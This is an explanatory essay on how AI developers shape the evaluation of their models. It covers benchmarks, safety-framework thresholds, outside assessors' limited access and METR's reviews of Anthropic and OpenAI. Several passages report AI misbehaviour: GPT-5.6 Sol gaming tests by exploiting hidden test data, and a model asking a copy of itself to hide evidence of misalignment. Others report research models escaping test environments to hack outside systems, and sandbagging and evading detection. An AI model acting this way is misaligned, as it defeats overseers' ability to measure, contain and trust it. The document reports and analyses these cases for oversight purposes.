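Developers also write benchmarks themselves. OpenAI created HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and GDPval, which tests models on work from dozens of occupations. To make SWE-bench Verified, it had software developers screen tasks from an academic benchmark and kept 500 of them.

A developer that writes a benchmark can choose tasks its models do well, but its models don't always score highest. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, its own results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first. A common way to make a benchmark difficult is to keep only the questions that the developer's current model gets wrong. This can put the developer at a disadvantage, because that model will score close to zero while an equally good rival with different weaknesses will get some of the questions right.

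The choice of judge may be a more serious problem. Many developer-built benchmarks require long answers, which are graded by an AI model, and the developer's own model is the convenient choice. The simulation in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* suggests that such a judge could favour models trained on similar text. Publishing the questions and grading instructions lets others repeat the grading with a different judge, but it also lets every developer train on the test.

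### Effort, tools and rivals

A developer that doesn't control a benchmark can still choose how to run it, and that choice can affect the score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in OpenAI's web app, where it could search the web, and six through Epoch AI's own software. It solved only four problems in both runs. Either run alone gives a score of 13%, while counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives 17%.

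Choosing between settings can inflate a score in the same way as choosing between versions. Suppose a developer tries four effort levels, with and without tools, using three prompts, for a total of 24 set-ups. If luck typically moves each score by about 2 points, the best of the 24 will be roughly 4 points too high on average, even if all the set-ups are equally good. Following the International Network's advice to keep some questions unseen for the final run would prevent this.

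Excluding even a few tasks can also change a score. When OpenAI reported 54.6% for GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified in April 2025, it left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they wouldn't run on its systems. OpenAI disclosed this and said that counting them as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. This let readers check whether a rival's score on all 500 tasks was really lower than GPT-4.1's.

A developer can make its model look better without changing any scores by choosing what to compare it with. It can move a third-ranked model to first place in a chart by leaving out the two competitors above it, or by comparing the model at maximum effort with older models at their default settings. An outside group that runs every model under the same rules prevents most of this, but the same rules can still favor some models. For example, a limit of a million tokens may be ample for one model but cut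 another off before it finishes. Reporting the scores and cost of each run at several limits would show whether one model leads at all of them or only at the setting its developer chose.

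## Who decides what counts as a capability?

Someone has to decide that an ability is worth measuring before anyone can measure it. FrontierMath exists because Epoch AI and OpenAI both cared about advanced mathematics. Benchmarks for how much electricity a model uses are far less well known.

In AI evaluation, an ontology is the set of categories people use to describe a model. The term comes from philosophy, where it means an account of what exists. Some of these categories cover the abilities and risks worth testing. Others cover what a model is, which might be a file of numbers, a product, an agent with tools, or even something that can suffer. Developers strongly influence both kinds.

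### How safety frameworks name the risks

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions each would call for. The level of ability at which the precautions apply is called a capability threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Through these laws, a developer's categories can end up binding its competitors.

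Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI that people rely on heavily, with enough access to sabotage something important
- AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself

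The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose them using five criteria, one of which was that the risk had to be measurable. That is sensible for a policy built on thresholds, but it keeps a harm off the list until somebody works out how to measure it, and people have less reason to try when the harm isn't listed. The same version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through other policies.

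OpenAI's list includes hacking, but Anthropic's has no separate threshold for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz finds this odd, while accepting that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to meet Anthropic's definition. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities, but no score on a hacking test would by itself cross any of the four thresholds.

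The two companies also define the same risk differently. The table compares their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | None | Like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Replacing researchers | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
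| Speed of progress | Twice the normal rate | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If AI tripled the speed of a company's progress, the company would be well past Anthropic's speed threshold but well short of OpenAI's. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that danger begins at its threshold. OpenAI's threshold also depends on what counts as a new generation of model, which OpenAI partly decides.

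The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development at the higher level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic lists security and monitoring projects it plans to complete, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry that it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. A company has more reason to set a threshold high if crossing it would stop work, so a lower threshold isn't necessarily a stricter policy.

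After a developer writes a threshold, it still has to choose a test. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons shows how a change of wording can change the test. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), that threshold depended on whether AI could "significantly help" attackers such as an expert-backed team. An uplift study would be a good way to test that.

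By July, the question was whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist for the whole job. A tester would have to check every stage of the work, because a model that helped greatly with four stages out of five might still not replace the specialist. The July wording is looser in one respect, since it covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the February version required far more. Mowshowitz thinks the specialist scenario is a reasonable main concern but worries about ignoring other routes to the same harm.

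### What the lists leave out

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, and Anthropic says that other policies and research cover other harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, examined how well developers report on those other harms. It covered 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations by outsiders, and included interviews with developers.

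They found that developers reported little on social impacts, often superficially, and were reporting less over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

Part of that contrast comes from what the researchers compared. An outside paper on bias exists because somebody wanted to study bias, whereas a developer publishes a release report whether or not it has that interest. Outside papers will therefore tend to look more thorough on their chosen subjects. The decline in developers' own reporting is stronger evidence, because it comes from comparing their recent reports with their earlier ones. But a release report can omit tests that the developer ran, so developers may be disclosing less rather than testing less.

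Outsiders can't fill every gap. Anyone with an account can test whether a model writes worse references for women than for men, but only the developer knows where its training data came from, what it paid the people who moderated disturbing content, or how much the computing cost. According to the interviews, developers give such disclosures low priority unless they affect sales or legal compliance. Developers therefore have little reason to report on the subjects that outsiders are least able to check.

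Naming an ability doesn't guarantee a good test of it. In *Measuring What Matters*, 42 researchers reviewed 445 AI benchmarks. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), around half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract ideas such as reasoning or harmlessness but didn't clearly define them. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models.

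Suppose one model answers 72% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 70%. The gap would have to be about nine points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if the two models tend to miss the same questions. Without a statistical test, a company can still claim in a press release that the higher-scoring model reasons better.

An undefined concept causes a different problem, because more data won't fix it. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a logic puzzle that also requires a complicated answer format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will look bad at logic. Another example is claiming that a model has doctor-level expertise because it scored well on medical exam questions, although exams are a small part of what doctors do.

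These weaknesses aren't specific to industry. Academics write many benchmarks, and an academic's vague definition of "reasoning" is no better than a developer's. But developers have more opportunity to exploit the vagueness, since they can choose whichever "reasoning" benchmark suits a launch.

### What OpenAI wants assessors to test

In September 2026 OpenAI published its priorities for outside safety assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document lists four areas to assess and seven principles for the work, and relies on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model's safety that can be tested with evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it includes the argument's assumptions and the remaining risk.

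OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases for training, evaluation, and internal and external use. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants them to attack the safeguards meant to prevent help with hacking and biological weapons, to see if they work, and to test how agents interact with access controls under realistic conditions.

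The list is demanding in some respects, since few companies would want an outsider to check whether their staff followed the rules. Asking for a specific, testable claim addresses the problem that the benchmark review found, because an assessor can show that such a claim is false.

But an assessor who starts from OpenAI's claims is working within OpenAI's categories. If OpenAI makes no claim about models that encourage users to depend on them emotionally, the assessor has no safety case to criticize. OpenAI's answer is that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". The value of that access will depend on whether assessors can use it to study a risk that OpenAI didn't list, have time to do so, and can publish the result. Under the seven principles, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

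### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a good example of the effect a definition can have, because the company revised the wording several times and an outside evaluator checked the result.

Since March 2025, Anthropic had used a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic completely rewrote its policy and left out the lower threshold.

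The public record is consistent with two readings. A sceptic could say that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models reached it. A more charitable view is that a threshold nobody can measure has little use, and that Anthropic had already promised to write reports on sabotage risk for more capable models whether or not they crossed it.

The rewritten policy set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress and described the edit as minor. Overall progress was the more natural reading, but the difference between the two readings is large.

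Anthropic gives an example of how it measures a doubling in a company's rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year, computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing grows 9-fold. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so a company that achieves an 81-fold increase in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

If computing still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in that year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is about four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easier ideas are found first.

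In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and overall progress by only about 1.2. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic would therefore have reached its threshold after a 20% speed-up in overall progress instead of a 100% one.

The baseline also changed. The February threshold used the 2018–2024 rate, but by July progress had to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended rate it had seen without them. Suppose an index of AI capability rose by an average of 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, by 14 a year in the fastest extended period without significant AI contributions, and by 24 a year now. Progress would be 2.4 times as fast as the old baseline and about 1.7 times as fast as the new one, so it would meet the February threshold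 but not the July one.

In another way, the July version is easier to meet, because Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough. It must also be plausible that AI automation is responsible for much of the doubling, and it must seem likely that the trend, if it continued, would bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse response options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of other evidence, including its own evaluations.

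*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that by August models were scoring too highly on Anthropic's best task-based tests for those tests to remain informative. Anthropic was also using an internal test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2.

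Anthropic wrote the test, owns the problems and set the 85% mark. Others would find it hard to write a better test of whether a model can do Anthropic's work, but also hard to judge whether the mark should be 85% or 65%, which is close to Model 2's score.

Other measures can make the change look far bigger than a doubling of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only one part of research, and a company can produce more code without making better models.

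The choice of models also affects the estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 in a September system card to about 1.7 in a later one, then to about 1.9 once the calculation included more internal models. Someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

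**The public and private reports.** The table shows how the public position changed over three months in 2026.

| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Filing for a stock market listing | Anthropic might not notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | Amended filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
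| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that models had crossed it by July 15 |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amended filing | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

METR had seen the private version of the August report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private report's figures that the acceleration was 1.97, and it thought the public version understated the speed-up. A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's public sentence was accurate. But it would also have been accurate at 1.1, and a reader deciding how worried to be would want to know the actual figure.

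No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's own estimate of the speed-up in October was also about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. So the disagreement was mostly about how to describe a borderline result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

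Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning of a greater danger: a year in which AI-driven research increases effective computing by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. If the normal annual increase is 9-fold, as in Anthropic's illustration, a thousandfold increase is only about three times the normal pace, because 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. The warning at twice the normal pace may therefore leave less margin before the danger than it seems from the huge numbers.

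The November system card for Mythos 5.2 and the filing a day later seem to contradict each other because the card covers one model, while the filing covers the pace of the company's research as a whole. In February, the threshold depended on what "a model" could do. The July version added the pace of progress as a separate way to meet it, so a company can now cross the threshold without any of its models doing so.

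That change makes sense if the acceleration comes from many models and tools working together. It also makes the threshold harder to check. Outsiders can test a model themselves, but they need to see the forecasts to check an expectation, and METR lists forecasts of future models' metrics among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore got the clearest statement, perhaps because a company can be sued for misleading them.

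Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold counts against this prediction, though the disappearance of the entry-level threshold in February somewhat supports it.

### What kind of thing is a model?

People can agree on a list of dangerous abilities and still disagree about whether a model has one of them, because they mean different things by "the model."

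The narrowest meaning of "model" is the file of weights. Someone who steals or downloads it can remove much of the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Customers use a product in which other software screens their questions and the model's answers. A third meaning is an agent, in which the model also has tools, memory and permission to act. In the invented hacking test from the first section, adding tools raised the same model's one-attempt score from 30 to 45.

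The statement "The model can't help with a cyberattack" could be true of the product and false of the weights. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers show that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and that they also consider internal tools, which have fewer restrictions than products. Press coverage of system cards rarely distinguishes between these, so a reader who sees "low risk" has to find out which of them the developer tested.

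For misalignment, Anthropic looks at something smaller than a model. As Mowshowitz quotes the August risk report, misalignment is "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would call it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. (The constitution is Anthropic's own statement of how Claude should act.)

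An advantage of this definition is that it would count a model as misaligned if it planned something harmful but produced a harmless answer, which a test of answers alone would miss. But Anthropic acknowledges that fully understanding the computation may require tools that don't exist yet, so neither outsiders nor Anthropic can apply the definition directly. Anthropic also writes the document that serves as one of the standards, and could change which computations count as misaligned by editing it. Mowshowitz suggests replacing "constitution" with a more general phrase so that people could apply the definition to other companies' models.

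The definition also excludes honest mistakes. An agent that wipes a database because it misread an instruction isn't misaligned under Anthropic's definition. Mowshowitz objects that this leaves out much of what has gone wrong in practice, and points to a series of failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Much of the harm there was incidental to what the AI was trying to do.

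**Could a model be harmed?** Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, as a dog's do. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* reports that in October 2026 the company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, except in research, fiction and other ordinary uses. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026), he thinks protecting models' welfare is very dangerous because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

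Both positions suit the companies that hold them. A model that might have feelings sounds advanced, and concern for it makes Anthropic look conscientious. If models are only tools, Microsoft owes them nothing and can sell them without awkward questions. These interests don't show that either side is wrong or insincere.

Outsiders can't check whether a model suffers, because there is no accepted test. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, since developers train models on how to talk about themselves. When Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, it found that the model's answers about its own experience depended heavily on how the interviewer framed the conversation. Anyone with an account can repeat this kind of test on a released model, which can at least show that the model's reports are unreliable.

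Suleyman's claim about control is easier to test. Researchers could train two copies of an open-weight model, only one of them on documents that treat its welfare as important, and compare how often each resists instructions or shutdown. A result from a small model might not hold for the largest ones, so someone would eventually have to repeat the experiment at a company that develops them. Suleyman has stated the risk more confidently than the published evidence supports, and a claim that protecting models' welfare is safe would also go beyond that evidence.

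### Does naming the categories confer authority?

One could argue that developers have the last word on what AI can do even if every test is honest:

1. People mostly find the abilities and harms that they have categories for.
2. Developers write the most detailed categories, and regulators, assessors and journalists adopt them.
3. Whoever writes a definition can rewrite it, and so change whether a model meets it without changing the model.
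4. Developers therefore largely decide what the public believes about their models.

Evaluators mostly find what they have categories for, but accidents can happen outside those categories. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the AI unintentionally had access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Once Anthropic found this, it was recognizable as a problem without any new category. But Anthropic found it only during a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI, so the lack of a suitable check delayed the discovery.

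The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Developers' frameworks helped shape several laws, but the 248 outside evaluations in the social-impact study show that researchers choose their own subjects when they can use a public model. They have much less freedom with unreleased models, because access usually comes with an agreement about what to test.

AI companies also adopt ideas developed elsewhere. OpenAI's "safety case" comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The best example from within AI is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to find the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. That August, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 included METR's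 estimate of the model's horizon, a little over two hours. Anthropic now describes its models as working "autonomously over longer time horizons".

METR's time-horizon measure spread without a developer defining it. It probably caught on because people can understand hours more easily than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. It also suits developers, because a rising line makes their products look better every few months. Its success therefore doesn't show that they would adopt an unflattering measure as readily. METR also made choices that affect the results. In the original paper, requiring models to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% made the horizons about five times shorter.

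The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure designed by an outside group, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic uses an internal version called AECI, and Cotra notes that METR's published measurement of Anthropic's acceleration relies on it. Anthropic supplies the numbers for this version. Outsiders can debate whether the index is a good one, but they can't calculate it for models they have no access to.

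Developers can rewrite their definitions, as the third premise requires, and Anthropic has done so for both AI research and biological weapons. However, Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and marks many of the changes, so anyone can compare them. The premise would be much stronger if the company kept no record of its edits.

Outsiders can also use a company's published definition to challenge the company. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra compared it with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had. There is no public evidence that the criticism caused the announcement, but Cotra could make the argument only because Anthropic had committed to a fairly precise number.

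The conclusion therefore seems too strong, at least for abilities that outsiders can measure. Developers set much of the agenda, but they can still be wrong about the results. METR disputed Anthropic's account using Anthropic's own categories, though it could do so only because it had seen the private report.

Outsiders may find it harder to make their own measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Tasks that still challenge the best models can take a skilled person days or weeks, so timing enough people on them is expensive. A developer can readily draw such tasks from its own engineers' past work, as Anthropic has done to build CoBench. To dispute CoBench's 85% mark, an outsider would need to see the problems and the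 models' answers.

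## What can outsiders check when the developer controls the evidence?

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 article in *Science*, computer security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves, including results from tests of unreleased models and from experiments on containing them. Holz was writing shortly after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but adds that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

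Outsiders can discover some incidents without the developer's help. When models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. A company can see an attack on its own servers, whoever is behind it, but those servers don't record what instructions a model had or how many similar attempts failed elsewhere. METR later published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but an investigator normally needs the developer's records to study a model's reasoning. Outsiders also can't detect a worrying result that harms nobody, such as a test in which an unreleased model nearly escapes.

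### What a developer can hold back

A developer usually decides which version of a model an outside tester gets, how long the tester can use it, what internal information comes with it, and what the tester may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company handles most of these decisions.

By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that it intends to release or that are ready for release. If such a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, the assessor can't tell whether the model has the knowledge to help. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave versions both with and without safeguards to the organisations that tested the model's hacking and biology capabilities.

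OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which leaves time to act on a bad result. But an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, and a tester who waits for the final version may have only a few days with it.

Some GPT-5 assessors could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. According to OpenAI, this let them identify scheming or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose during a test) that the answers alone might not have revealed. OpenAI also selected some of its own test results to share.

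The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, recommends in its report on third-party assessment that assessors get "only the minimum information necessary". This is ordinary security practice, but someone has to decide what is necessary before the assessor has seen anything, and only the developer knows what information exists.

According to the Forum's report, a developer's test is also hard to repeat because an outsider needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the developer may regard some of its techniques as trade secrets. An outsider can instead review the test's method, but that won't catch mistakes in running it. An outsider can also review the developer's whole safety argument, but the documents describe how safeguards should work, which may not be how they do work.

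OpenAI used a review of this kind for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. Its staff trained the model further to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside groups to criticise the method and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Because the weights are public, a well-funded group could still repeat the experiment, which nobody outside the company could do if the weights were secret.

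### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. One lets an assessor use its work in research and academic publications if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval in advance. The excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy can prevent mistakes, but whether a model can do something is often a matter of interpretation, and a company may sincerely regard an unwelcome interpretation as an error.

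The contract defines confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract itself. Each version of a model counts separately, and a version is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date. OpenAI is unlikely ever to release a version of GPT-5 without safeguards. On a plain reading, findings that depend on such a version therefore stay confidential even after GPT-5 is on sale, unless OpenAI approves their release.

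Another, looser excerpt lets researchers publish results from generally available versions without approval and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, although trade secrets remain protected. Two years is still a long delay in this field, since someone who learned something about GPT-5 just before its launch in August 2025 might have to wait until the summer of 2027 to publish it. These excerpts are illustrations, and a well-known evaluator may be able to negotiate better terms.

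OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free model use, and says payment never depends on the results. Some decline, but that doesn't remove the other conditions on their work. METR, for example, takes no fees from developers, yet it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

For that evaluation, in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and a guide to running the model in its Codex software.

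METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, but the model cheated too often for the result to mean much. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

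Cheating causes so much trouble because a model's success rate depends on how the tester counts it. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tester excludes the tasks on which it cheated. METR tried all three approaches on its real data.

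| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

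The failed measurement made METR more dependent on OpenAI, although OpenAI's control over access doesn't seem to have caused the failure, and nothing in METR's account suggests that more access would have fixed it. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

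OpenAI also told METR about misbehaviour inside the company, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, since it suggested that the company would catch worse misbehaviour. But if a later model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that no conventional test before release can tell which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR also has to trust the company to report the incidents.

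Before METR could publish, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says the review changed none of its conclusions or its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Because the conclusions were fairly reassuring, OpenAI had little reason to break the informal understanding. A harsh report published unchanged would have been better evidence that the understanding works.

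A similar review had removed little from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got far more information from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews.

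Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, and figures on computing, headcount and its own staff's use of AI. It also showed METR forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself. Company records are more useful than a few weeks of testing for finding out how quickly models have been improving, so this gap is smaller than it sounds.

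Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to "well-specified tasks", which software or another model can grade. METR cautioned that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

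The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, other methods of analysis | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index including all developers' models | 1.4 times | – |

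The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on choices in the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including those alternatives gives a wider range, from barely any change in Anthropic's progress to almost a tripling.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or its earlier scores may have been too low. Suppose the index is now rising by 20 points a year and previously appeared to rise by 10. The pace seems to have doubled, but if the true earlier rate was 14 points a year, it has increased by a factor of only about 1.4.

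METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace doubled, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR included a table in its report showing what it could and could not discuss. The table below combines METR's table with descriptions by Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Cotra.

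| Subject | What readers got | What METR couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | AECI results and METR's overall estimate | Estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures |
| Role of AI | The estimate of about 80%, some staff comments and poll results | Most of the reasoning behind the estimate |
| Bottlenecks | A conclusion that METR saw none holding progress back | Details of the possible bottlenecks |
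| Future progress | Staff reports of "signs of life" in more autonomous research | Forecasts for future models |

### Reading a conclusion without its evidence

Readers can partly check the claim about speed by applying the Epoch index to Anthropic's public models, though not to the unreleased ones that show the acceleration most clearly.

Readers can also infer a little about the hidden evidence. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 and METR's overall judgement was about 2, so the hidden evidence probably didn't suggest a very different number. It also left METR uncertain, since METR still wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

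Outsiders have a much harder time checking why progress sped up. Benchmark scores rise whether the improvement comes from AI, new employees or a lucky idea. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. Readers have little information about why METR settled on about 80%.

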